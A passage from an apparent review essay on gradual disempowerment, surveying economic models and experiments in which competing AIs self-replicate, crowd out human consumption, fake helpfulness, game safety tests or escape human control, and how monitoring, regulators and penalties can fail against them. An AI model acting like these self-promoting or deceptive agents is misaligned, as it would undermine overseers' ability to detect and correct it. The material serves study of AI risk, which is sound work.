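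Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. A belief that ruins the people who hold it usually dies out with their community, and this has limited how harmful beliefs can become. AIs that write, recommend and read most of the world's content could sustain such a belief without human followers. A mild early case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers reported them, and the reports entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. People did most of the spreading, but the case shows that a pattern can last partly because AIs reproduce it easily.

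These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and a government that might have restrained them comes to depend on their taxes.

### A state that lives on taxes from AI

A government that gets most of its revenue from income tax might consider spending $10 billion on technical schools. If the graduates earn an extra $40 billion over their careers and the treasury collects 30% of that, it gets back $12 billion, so even a finance minister who cared nothing for the students would approve the plan. If AI later does most of the work and the same schooling adds only $5 billion to earnings, the treasury gets back $1.5 billion. The government could still build the schools for the students' benefit, but it would lose $8.5 billion, and building power stations for data centres would bring in more money.

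*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how this dependence on AI companies might begin. Mass unemployment would cut income tax revenue just as more people needed welfare. The government would have to make a deal with AI companies to tax profits and capital instead, and the companies would gain influence over what the state pays for. Countries without large AI companies would be worse off, because foreign firms can move their profits to tax havens.

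The government also becomes less dependent on its soldiers and police. Rulers have always had to worry that troops might refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives. Automated forces wouldn't refuse, and AI surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but voters would have fewer ways to punish a government that ignored the results. Citizens could still ask the state to share out the profits from AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who had already lost their economic influence would then rely on the state for their income too.

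Their main evidence is the history of states that live on oil money and so need little from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes on AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs, subsidies and health care. But citizens of both countries have little say in politics, so the comparison supports the fear that people will lose their political voice better than the fear that they will starve.

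Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil, and it has remained one. Its example suggests that a state's income matters less if strong institutions exist before the money arrives. This fits the recommendation in *Position* that governments pass AI taxes early, while they still have reasons to look after their citizens.

Politicians in democracies compete for pensioners' votes, even though most pensioners no longer have jobs or serve in the army, and many receive more from the treasury than they pay in. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and among soldiers and officials who would object if a government cancelled elections. Voting could therefore protect people after they stopped paying income tax, as long as the state still needed other people to enforce its decisions. The protection would be much weaker if the state had also automated its police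 and army.

Selection among states is also weaker than selection among firms. A company that keeps losing money closes, but states rarely disappear, and North Korea has survived for decades with a weak economy. States mostly change because they imitate or fear one another. Kulveit and colleagues quote research on competing states which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory". This is plausible for weapons, since a state that falls behind may lose a war. It is less plausible for pensions, since a state that pays generous ones may only grow a little more slowly.

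### Who would own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes its economics. It argues that if AIs do all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among easily copied workers could drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't require people to let AIs own anything, because an investor can leave every decision to an AI and still own the money it makes.

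The last point identifies a gap in the paper's argument, because a firm that dismisses its human managers still has shareholders. But the critique accepts that a small fraction of people would own most of the capital. For example, an economy of 100 people, all of whom work, might have a total income of 100 units, with 60 paid in equal wages and 40 going to owners of capital. If ten people own 70% of the capital, the other 90 receive 54 units in wages and 12 from their capital, or 66% of the total. If AI then triples output and takes every job, those 90 people receive 30% of 300 units, which is 90. They are richer on average, but their share has fallen from 66% to 30%, and anyone who owned no capital has no income.

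Kulveit and colleagues would call it relative disempowerment when most people lose influence without becoming poorer. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AIs outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Owning capital makes the absolute kind less likely for the people who own it, but does much less to prevent the relative kind.

Owners of capital could also fall behind. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge gives the example of England's landed aristocrats, who started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, adds that kings once owned everything and still ended up as figureheads. If a family's wealth grows by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 20%, the family will be about 2.7 times as rich after 20 years, but its share of the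 economy will have fallen by 93%.

Investors today can cheaply buy a small piece of every listed company, which most aristocrats could not do. This would protect them if the firms behind the growth sold shares to the public, but not if those firms stayed private or operated in countries that restricted foreign owners. The aristocrats' decline is also a fairly gentle precedent, since many stayed rich after losing power.

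All of this assumes that property rights survive. *Dos Capital*, a blog post, questions whether the law would protect human property indefinitely and on an enormous scale, and argues that AIs would end up controlling all the capital if they could own it. *AI and the Human Condition*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson of Stratechery, questions whether ownership would matter, because if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything and people may not need to own the robots. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI that capable still under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it.

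Thompson's doubt weakens the reply from ownership, because property rights depend on courts and police to enforce them. A state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to defend their shares, so the reply holds only if the argument about states fails.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal rule under which AIs would act through corporations with human owners. In response to the fear of disempowerment, it argues that the returns from automation "will flow *somewhere*". The rule would direct the profits to people, but it would not ensure that the owners understood what their companies were doing. The paper also acknowledges that an AI's private goals may differ from its owner's.

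### Whether the powerful would lose control too

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that even if most citizens lost their influence, the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies would still be in charge. It doubts that these leaders would compete until they had all lost power, because there are only a few dozen of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and honest AI advisers could warn them that their rivalry was about to make them lose control. It guesses that a world in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

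That is only one person's estimate, but the reasoning is sound if the AIs are obedient. It answers the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but not the claim that most people would. Competition would hardly have kept AI in check if a few dozen people ended up controlling everything.

The same critique then tries to build a better case for the paper, in which AIs are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. About 20 leading companies compete, and hundreds more adapt their models. Customers like AIs that flatter them and come to accept that AIs spend some resources on pointless projects of their own. People who object start fewer companies and use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. Some change their beliefs to fit their work. In this story, selection acts on people's attitudes to AI as well as on firms, which makes it harder for a few leaders to stop.

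The notes also suggest that people could deal with these problems as they appear, because they would appear slowly. This is reasonable if the early signs are alarming. But if wages rise before they collapse, as in the paper's model, voters may see little to object to while they still have the most power to act.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback loops described by Kulveit and colleagues all make matters worse, and that their account mostly leaves out opposition, which could slow or reverse the process. People might strike, vote for new parties or reject AI because of what they expect it to do, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would organise to stop the process and answer "not necessarily", since the firms gaining money would also gain political influence. Jedlička is right that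 they say little about how large such a movement could become. His objection makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but he expects major social conflict, so it does not suggest that the future is safe.

### Firms that gain by keeping people

The couriers that dismissed their checkers prospered because they saved the cost of checking and didn't pay for their mistakes. If unchecked decisions cost the company $3 per contract in lost parcels and refunds, its costs would be $98, and the rival that kept its checkers would win at $97. Competition would then protect human oversight. If the $3 fell instead on injured pedestrians who couldn't prove who was at fault, the company without checkers would still have lower costs and win. The economists have a good answer to this part of the argument where the makers and users of AI bear the cost of its errors.

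Keeping people involved may not be enough, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with independent AIs, they will compete with teams of people and AIs. If members of these teams leave the judgement to the AI and the teams still win business, important work could drift away from human values even while humans are still doing it. For example, a loan officer who signs off 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which gives her little influence over them.

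*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms choose their size and their mix of people and machines. In one case, firms gradually reduce their share of people as AI improves. In another, where every firm already uses only people or only machines, a small improvement can wipe out all the human-only firms at once. If a human firm can produce a report for $50 and a machine firm's cost falls from $51 to $49, customers have a reason to switch even though AI has barely improved. The human firms may have had plenty of orders until then, which is another reason not to count on an early warning.

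*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) offers a simpler model but weaker evidence. It measures people's economic power by their share of all labour income and assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. The decline in human power follows from those choices. Because the measure leaves out income from capital, the model can't show whether owning shares would protect anyone.

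### The economists' mechanism with different customers

Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist replacing people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is Alchian's account of how markets select firms. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same mechanism when it predicts that firms will replace managers with AI because firms that refuse would be at an immediate disadvantage.

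Kulveit and colleagues, unlike Hendrycks, cite economists directly. They draw on Hanson's book about an economy of uploaded human minds, and on work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on whether AI could make basic necessities unaffordable. Their argument is consistent with the economists' claim that competition rewards firms for serving whoever pays them. They add that people can pay mainly because they work, so once people no longer worked, the same competition would reward firms for serving someone else.

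Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool because he fears that a few AI companies will absorb much of the economy and use their market power politically. He also admits that some dangers would remain even if AI were cheap and widely available, since elites would no longer depend on workers however many companies sold it. Breaking up a monopoly would lower the price of replacing people with AI, which would help customers but could also speed up the replacement.

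Rules that bind every competitor may therefore do more than extra competitors would. If the law required every courier company to employ checkers, both firms would have costs of $97 again and neither could win by dismissing its checkers. Kulveit and colleagues support taxes on AI revenue and mandatory oversight of critical decisions, but they call such limits stopgaps, because firms have more to gain from evading a rule when it costs them more profit. They also worry that countries without such rules will grow faster. A national law can reach couriers because they have to deliver parcels where their customers live, but an accounting firm could move its AI to another country and keep the same clients.

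## Economic models of selection among AIs

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for a formal model. He pointed out on Marginal Revolution that evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and he proposed two simple ingredients for a model of competing AIs.

People will drive part of the selection by copying and recommending the AIs that please them, as they already did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants any more than they want ruthless employees, though he acknowledged that it might depend on the job.

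The other ingredient is the incentive contract. Suppose the owner of a shop can't watch her manager. If she pays him a salary, he may slack. If he pays her $50,000 a year and keeps the remaining profit, he gains every dollar his effort brings in, so he will work as hard as the work is worth. This arrangement is ideal only if he is risk-neutral, meaning he cares about his average income and doesn't mind ups and downs. A risk-averse manager wants the owner to share the risk, but then he keeps less of what he earns, so he works less. Cowen thought people could write such contracts with AIs, at least for a while, and would stop investing in AIs that shirked completely. He complained that Hendrycks had illustrated incentives mostly with odd cases, such as a dog that pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them.

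By October 2023, the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes had written a model in which people end up with nothing left to consume, even though markets function well and people can always unplug the machines.

### Competitive equilibrium and evolutionary stability

The model combines an idea from economics with one from biology. A competitive equilibrium, also called Walrasian after the nineteenth-century French economist Léon Walras, is a set of prices at which supply matches demand in every market and nobody can do better by buying or selling something else. No single buyer or seller is big enough to set the price. If customers want 1,200 loaves at $2 and bakers bring only 1,000, the price rises until the quantities are equal.

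Economists value this idea because of the first welfare theorem, which is the formal basis for much of their confidence in competition. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, no rearrangement of a competitive equilibrium could make one person better off without making someone else worse off, even if everybody is selfish. These conditions include that people know what they are buying and pay for any harm they do to bystanders.

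A population is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers who behave differently can't spread through it. Where everyone drives on the left, for example, the few who try driving on the right crash, so driving on the left is stable. An equilibrium can lack this stability, much as a pencil balanced on its tip falls at a slight push.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether a competitive equilibrium remains stable when a copying error produces a few machines with slightly different software. At first, the altered machines are too few to affect prices. If they multiply faster than the others, the equilibrium is unstable.

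### An economy in which machines build machines

The model economy has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good, which stands for everything people want. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each firm runs one machine, a unit of hardware with an AI installed on it. People decide how much electricity the machine gets, and the AI decides how to divide the output between new machines and consumption goods.

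In one economic model, each AI has a type, which is the number of new machines it builds before it makes consumption goods for people. A machine of type 1 puts its first unit of output into building one new machine and the rest into consumption goods, while a machine of type 1.2 builds 1.2 new machines first. Every new machine carries an exact copy of its maker's software. Machines last for one round of production, so the population stays level if each one replaces itself exactly once. The model is meant to represent robots that build robots, and also companies' use of AI to help train new AI, which has already begun.

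In an invented example, an economy has 100 units of electricity, and M machines together produce 400M/(M + 100) units of output. Each extra machine adds less than the one before because the machines have to share the electricity.

| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
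| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines of type 1. Then a machine, a unit of electricity and a consumption good each cost $1. A firm spends $2 on a machine and its electricity, makes one machine and one consumption good, and sells them for $2. People earn $100 by selling electricity and spend it on the 100 consumption goods.

### When buyers can read the software

If everyone understands each machine's software perfectly, machines with different software can sell at different prices. Suppose machines of type 1, which build one copy of themselves, sell for $1, and machines that build more than one copy sell for nothing. A firm that got a machine of type 1.2 for free would leave it unplugged, because $1 of electricity would produce 1.2 worthless machines and 0.8 consumption goods worth 80 cents, a loss of 20 cents. The machine would therefore leave no copies. Ely and Szentes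 prove that an equilibrium with such prices is both efficient and evolutionarily stable.

But they prove only that such prices can exist. The market would also be in equilibrium if every machine sold for $1 whatever its software. Firms would then have no reason to give machines of type 1.2 less electricity, and those machines would take over. Transparency lets buyers contain self-promoting machines, but only if buyers pay less for them.

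In the opposite case, buyers know nothing about the software, so all machines cost the same. The owner of a type 1.2 machine now sells 1.2 machines and 0.8 consumption goods for the usual $2. Hanson's argument relies on owners losing money when their AIs misbehave, but this owner loses nothing, because the extra machines sell for as much as the missing goods would have. The number of type 1.2 machines therefore grows by a fifth every generation, and the efficient equilibrium collapses.

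In the example, the market settles at 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity and just enough output to replace itself. People consume nothing. This outcome is evolutionarily stable because machines that made 0.9 copies of themselves and a few consumption goods would leave fewer descendants each generation and die out.

### Why a small imperfection is enough

Real buyers would be somewhere in between, unable to predict an AI's behaviour from its code but able to observe roughly what it had produced. Ely and Szentes therefore let buyers see, with some random error, how many machines a seller's machine built. They find that even if the errors are tiny, the only stable outcome is again the one in which people consume nothing.

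Suppose the error can be as large as 0.22 of a machine in either direction, with large errors much rarer than small ones. Type 1 machines will then give readings between 0.78 and 1.22. While every machine on the market is type 1, buyers rightly attribute any reading in this range to error and pay the same price. Only a reading above 1.22 proves that a machine is self-promoting. Assume buyers respond as harshly as possible, by scrapping all copies of any machine that gives such a reading.

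Buyers detect a machine of type 1.01 only if the error is close to its maximum, which is very rare. In general, a machine that makes ε more copies than it should has an advantage of ε, and in this example buyers catch it with a probability of about 10ε². At ε = 0.01, the advantage of 0.01 exceeds the penalty of 0.001, so the machine spreads. At ε = 0.2, the penalty of 0.4 exceeds the advantage of 0.2, so it dies out.

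| Extra copies per machine (ε) | Chance that buyers catch it (10ε²) | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1.009 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 1.024 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.990 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.720 |

Halving the deviation halves the advantage but cuts the penalty to a quarter. However strict the market is, a small enough deviation will therefore pay. The authors show this in general terms. Let h be the machine's type, a the largest possible error, and G(x) the probability that the error is no greater than x. The number of surviving copies is then at least

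h × G(1 + a − h)

This equals 1 when h is 1. Its rate of change as h increases is

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

where g measures how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the gain from making more copies and the second is the loss from getting caught more often. Close to h = 1 the first term is almost 1. The second is almost 0, because errors near the maximum hardly ever happen. Surviving copies therefore always increase at first.

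More accurate readings don't prevent the takeover, but they slow it down. In the example, the fastest-spreading machines gain about 2.4% per generation and double in number every 29 generations. If the largest error were ten times smaller, a self-promoting machine could gain at most about 0.025% per generation, and doubling would take about 2,800 generations. For machines that replace themselves weekly, doubling would take 53 years instead of seven months. The theorem covers only where the economy ends up, so it doesn't establish whether people would have decades to notice the takeover.

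### What people could do about it

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Only machines copy the software, and people can't repair or replace it.
- Buyers judge each machine by a single reading.
- Buyers treat all the readings that a machine of type 1 could give in the same way.
- The largest errors are extremely rare.
- An AI divides its output in the same way whatever its owner does.
- No government intervenes as consumption goods run short.

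Buyers could most simply improve monitoring enough to change the result by pooling their readings. In the example, a single reading is typically wrong by about 0.09, so nobody could use it to tell type 1.01 from type 1. But the average of 10,000 readings from machines with the same software would typically be wrong by 0.0009, which would make the extra 1% obvious. The more a self-promoting family spreads, the more readings buyers have to detect it with. Records of ancestry, which Rana and Singh want developers to keep, would show buyers which readings to pool. Pooling fails if the errors are the same for every copy, as they would be if the AI could hide some of the machines it built.

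The result also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. If the reading could be wrong by up to 0.1 and every error within that range were equally likely, buyers would catch a machine of type 1.01 about 5% of the time. Its advantage is only 1%, so it would die out, and the efficient equilibrium would survive. The paper's assumption is reasonable, though, because most real measurements have many small errors and a few large ones.

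A regulator could also act on suspicion, without waiting for proof. Suppose it orders owners to scrap every machine with a reading above about 1.17, along with all its copies. This would destroy 2.5% of the machines of type 1, and the rest would have to make slightly more copies to compensate. But it would destroy 3.6% of the machines of type 1.01, which is enough to cancel their advantage, and 10% of those of type 1.05. The market wouldn't do this by itself. While self-promoting machines are rare, a machine with a reading of 1.18 is almost certainly fine, so no individual buyer gains by refusing it. Everyone benefits if the suspicious machines disappear, but each buyer would rather others bear the cost.

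Retraining would be even more effective. If people kept a clean copy of the software and reinstalled it on a random 3% of machines in each generation, they would wipe out self-promoting machines without having to detect them, because those machines can spread at only 2.4% per generation. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that people can't modify the software.

This assumption also explains why the worst outcome is stable. When there are 300 machines and nothing to eat, a machine that made any food would be the most valuable one, and anyone who could copy its software would do so. In the model nobody can, because software spreads only when the machine running it builds another machine. Today's developers copy AIs from files they keep, so a customer's AI can't pass on its flaws just by working. The model will fit better if AIs come to write those files too, because then nobody may have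 software they know to be clean.

People might also scrap surplus machines. In the model, disposing of a machine costs something, however little. According to a footnote, free disposal would not change the analysis qualitatively, but the paper doesn't prove this. The paper also compares only the beginning and the end of the process. In the example, consumption would fall from 100 units to 67 while the number of machines doubled, and voters would probably object well before consumption reached zero.

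The model shows that competition among honest firms doesn't necessarily correct a harmful trait that multiplies, even when the firms have good information that discloses a tiny error. To correct the trait, people have to add something, such as shared records, a regulator or a clean copy. The model doesn't predict that AI will starve people.

### Cowen's reply

Cowen welcomed an earlier draft in October 2023 because "we finally have a model of some of these claims", as he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested three changes, none of which appears in the January 2024 version.

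He would drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both machines and electricity doubles output. If costs rose with scale, he argued, powerful machines would have more difficulty reproducing. This would limit the total number of machines, but in the example scarce electricity already caps it at 300. Self-promoting machines win at first by replacing other machines, not by adding to the total. Rising costs would penalise a machine that tried to build three copies much more than one that built 1.01, but the small deviations are the ones that upset the efficient equilibrium.

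Cowen also wanted a richer choice of contracts between people and machines, his second ingredient from April, which the model lacks. As he read it, the only thing people can do is destroy a mutant when they detect one. The model includes only part of his first ingredient. People choose which machines to buy and how much electricity each gets, so they can favour machines that serve them, but they can't copy the ones they like. That omission matters more than the lack of contracts, because an AI that always divides its output in the same way wouldn't respond to a contract anyway.

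His third suggestion was to let mutant machines grow at the expense of other machines instead of people. The owners of those other machines would then lose money and have a reason to fight back, which would restore the safeguard that Hanson relies on. In the model as it stands, this safeguard can fail because the self-promoting machine reduces what is left for everyone without taking from anyone in particular.

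### Markets that select the wrong firms

Economists doubted market selection long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Friedman and, more cautiously, Alchian had argued that competition favours firms that maximise profit. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which most surviving firms do not maximise profit.

In their model, a firm has a reserve of capital, earns an uncertain income, and decides how much to pay its owners. It goes bankrupt when the reserve runs out. Owners have to wait for any money the firm saves, and beyond some point extra capital earns too little to justify the wait. A firm that maximises the value of its payments to owners therefore pays out everything above that point. Because its reserve never grows past this limit, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually bankrupt it.

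Suppose a profit-maximising firm keeps a reserve that leaves it with a 1% chance of failing each year. It has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. A more cautious firm pays out less and adds the rest to its reserve. If its yearly chance of failure starts at 1% and halves every year as the reserve grows, its chance of ever failing is only about 2%. Investors will still finance such a firm as long as its returns match what they can get elsewhere. Even if new firms of every kind keep arriving, almost all the old ones will eventually be cautious firms.

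The firms that last in this model are those that pay their owners less than they could, as in the machine economy. But the process can take centuries, and a firm that fails after 80 good years may have served its owners better than one that survives by always holding back cash. Dutta and Radner leave open whether takeovers would change the result, and a buyer would have good reason to take over a firm that held too much cash.

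*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) separates two claims that Friedman's argument treats as one. The first is that profit-maximising firms drive out the rest, and the second is that the economy then behaves as the textbooks describe. In a model without uncertainty, in which firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, the first claim is true under reasonable conditions, but the second can still be false. If prices respond strongly to output, firms that did well last year expand and push down their own prices, other firms then do better and expand in turn, and the economy may cycle indefinitely. In one of the paper's examples, the economy produces less than it could with the same resources.

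Adding investors further weakens Friedman's argument. If all investors judged firms correctly, bad firms would never get any money, and there would be none for selection to remove. If investors disagree, selection acts on the investors, and those with mistaken beliefs don't always lose. In some of the examples their wealth grows, and their continued investment keeps unprofitable firms in business.

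These results weaken the economists' case for relying on competition and part of the pessimists' case. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge to lose to firms that don't. If markets select as unreliably as Blume and Easley's examples suggest, investors who believe in human managers might keep human-run firms going for a long time. Both models show only that such outcomes are possible, not how often they happen.

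### Models in which people reward the AIs they like

Cowen's first ingredient is central to three models from 2026. In one, by Harris, people allot computing power to AIs that design their own successors. He finds that long-run success depends on the whole line of descendants, not on how good the first AI is, so even an AI that people love will die out if it designs bad successors. Uneven growth also leaves a family smaller than its average growth suggests. If one family's computing power doubles every generation and another's alternately triples and stays the same, the average multiplier is 2 for both, but after two generations the first has grown fourfold and the second only threefold.

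Harris shows that choosing the best AIs does not necessarily make them steadily better. Improvement is certain only under extra conditions, in particular that success has an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of producing an exact copy of itself that also keeps copying itself exactly. Even then, people may be badly off if success and human benefit are only loosely related and there is no limit to how bad the AIs' effects can be. Because his model also selects for deceiving human judges, he suggests allotting computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human opinion. This would remove the reward for flattering a judge, but it would work only for things people know how to measure, and a program's speed is much easier to check than an adviser's honesty.

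*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats safety tests as the source of selection. Simulated models pass on their training data, designs and training goals, and those that score well on tests leave more descendants. Most of the simulated testing strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly but had little real value. Neither better evaluators nor tests that adapted to the models prevented this on their own without a large loss of performance. Only combining them improved performance, reduced deception and increased real value. The result is plausible, since a fixed test is easier to learn, but the simulation's creators decided how deception works in it.

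*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to the model Cowen asked for. It starts from Butler's hope that machines will treat people kindly because the machines depend on them. Lo is a finance economist at MIT, and the model resembles an investment problem in which each copy of an AI can either use some of its resources to help people or use everything to reproduce. People sometimes give extra resources to the AIs that help them, but they make mistakes about which ones do.

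Suppose people reward 90% of the helpful AIs and, by mistake, 10% of the selfish ones, so a helpful AI is 80 percentage points more likely to get a reward. If helping uses up 10% of an AI's resources, a reward worth 12.5% makes up for this on average, because 80% of 12.5% is 10%. With any larger reward, selection favours AIs that always help. If people judged correctly only 60% of the time, the reward would have to be worth 50% to make up for the loss. This is good formal support for the economists, since a customer who can tell a helpful AI from a selfish one fairly well doesn't have to pay much more for the helpful one.

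But the reward has to go to the particular AIs that helped. Suppose an AI makes people richer, and they spend the money on AIs of every kind. The AI's selfish competitors then gain just as much without giving anything up to help, so the helpful AI falls behind. Lo and Zhao therefore reject Butler's argument in its simple form. Machines that depend on people have no reason to be kind unless people treat kind machines better than unkind ones.

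Helping can survive even without such rewards, as a kind of insurance. Copies of an AI share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them. If people restore the helpful copies first, a family that never helps will lose nearly everything when a fault occurs. Selection then favours families that help some of the time. The table applies the paper's formula to a case in which such a fault occurs in 2% of AI generations and helping uses 10% of resources.

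| How accurately people choose which AIs to restore | Share of helpful activity if AIs can't restore themselves | Share if AIs can do so a tenth as well as people can |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Insurance alone thus supports little helpfulness among AIs, and a modest ability to recover without people removes most of it. An AI could acquire that ability by investing in its own repair. Growth in the number of AIs would also reduce helpfulness this much, because a fixed amount of human help would be spread across more of them. In some versions of the model, the human population then dies out. If the AIs can't recover at all without people, however, they collapse before that happens.

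The model also shows what can go wrong when people punish selfish AIs. Suppose helping reduces an AI's copies by 10%, people misjudge one AI in ten, and a selfish AI can appear helpful by giving up 15% of its copies or escape human control by giving up 20%. A penalty that removes less than about 12% of an offender's copies is too weak, because selfish AIs still outgrow helpful ones. A penalty above about 56% is too strong, because mistaken punishment reduces honest AIs' copies so much that AIs faking helpfulness outgrow them. The regulator who scraps suspicious machines would face the same difficulty, since machines that falsified their readings would outgrow honest ones if doing so reduced their copies by less than 2.5%. More accurate judgement solves the problem better than harsher punishment. With one mistake in 50 instead of one in ten, any penalty above about 10% would favour genuine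 help.

Good behaviour that people enforce by punishment can also disappear when the punishment stops. If helpful AIs then leave 5% fewer copies than selfish ones in each generation, and AIs go through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish AIs will fall to about 8% of its initial value in that time.

The weakest part of the model is its treatment of people. Judging AIs takes effort, and people who don't make that effort benefit from those who do, so Lo and Zhao conclude that careful judges may die out. But they treat careful judgement as an inherited trait that spreads or disappears over human generations. In practice, companies and governments pay people to evaluate AIs and can hire more evaluators within months. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they don't derive the effects of AI on people from a model of production, and that their thresholds are theoretical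 conditions, not forecasts.

### Contracts with AIs

None of these models fully includes Cowen's second ingredient. The rewards in Lo and Zhao's model depend on behaviour, as a bonus does, but the AIs don't change their behaviour to earn them. Instead, the rewards make some AIs multiply faster than others. Over many generations the result may look much like that of a good contract, but a contract could affect an AI's behaviour immediately.

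The same model helps answer Cowen's question of whether AIs would be risk-neutral. Suppose an AI's strategy triples the family's numbers in half of all generations and cuts them to a tenth in the other half. The numbers grow by 55% per generation on average, but they fall by 70% over one good generation and one bad one. Selection therefore works against gambles that affect all copies together, even when average growth is high. It works much less against gambles that each copy takes separately, because good and bad luck cancel out across the family. A contract like the shop manager's might therefore suit AIs that do thousands of unrelated jobs better than one that manages a whole power grid.

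The shop manager also had to be able to pay his $50,000 in a bad year. An AI that owns nothing can share in gains but not in losses, which gives it a reason to gamble. Suppose it can start a project that has an even chance of making $100,000 or losing $200,000, and its contract gives it 10% of any profit. On average, the AI would gain $5,000 and its owner would lose $55,000. People could avoid this by requiring the AI to put up its own money, but they would first have to let it own some, and an AI with savings depends less on its owner.

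## Experiments that put programs and AI agents under selection

Experiments with real programs can reveal behaviour that nobody planned, whereas an economic model shows only the consequences of behaviour its author assumed. Researchers were running such experiments long before language models existed.

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray put a self-copying program 80 instructions long into the memory of a simulated computer called Tierra. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and the system occasionally changed an instruction at random. Ray gave the programs no goal, but those that copied themselves faster became more common. When memory filled up, the system deleted mostly the oldest programs. Soon programs of only 45 instructions appeared. These parasites had no copying code and used a neighbour's instead, and because they were short, they multiplied quickly. Some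 of their hosts then became immune, and later programs exploited the parasites in turn.

Tierra matches the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody controls copying. Its parasites were selfish in the behavioural sense, though they had no desires. They didn't take over, because they couldn't reproduce without hosts and declined when hosts became scarce. But Tierra's programs did no work for anyone, so no customers could reject a parasite.

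In the breeder scenario, where people decide what counts as success, the usual problem is a measure that rewards the wrong thing. When the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, some grew tall and picked up speed by falling over. Sims saw the problem and changed the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects surprises from similar experiments. Joel Lehman and colleagues selected what they considered the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how common such surprises are.

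### A market for arithmetic

A wrong answer may be hard to spot. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built two small markets that differed in whether anyone paid attention to mistakes. Twenty agents sold answers to arithmetic problems, such as one five-digit multiplication minus another. They all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task.

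Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The first market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The second had no fine for wrong answers but charged one unit for each token (a chunk of text about as long as a short word) the agent wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts, reworded by the language model. Nobody told the model or the agents what the market rewarded, so the agents had no opportunity to scheme.

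For comparison, the researchers ran a version without money, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied the others at random. They ran each version ten times for 25 rounds.

| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
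| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the first market, a right answer earned an agent 100 units and a wrong one lost it 400, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to stay in business. In the second, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lasted until its 17th. Language models usually get long sums right only if they write out the steps, so the agents that lasted were those that guessed. By the end, their prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

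The version with random replacement helps separate selection from changes in copying. Accuracy seemed to rise there too, perhaps because the language model tends to add advice to be careful when it rewords a prompt. With only ten runs, the rise could also be chance. If the tendency is real, the two parts of the Price equation had opposite effects in the token market, and selection lowered accuracy by more than copying raised it.

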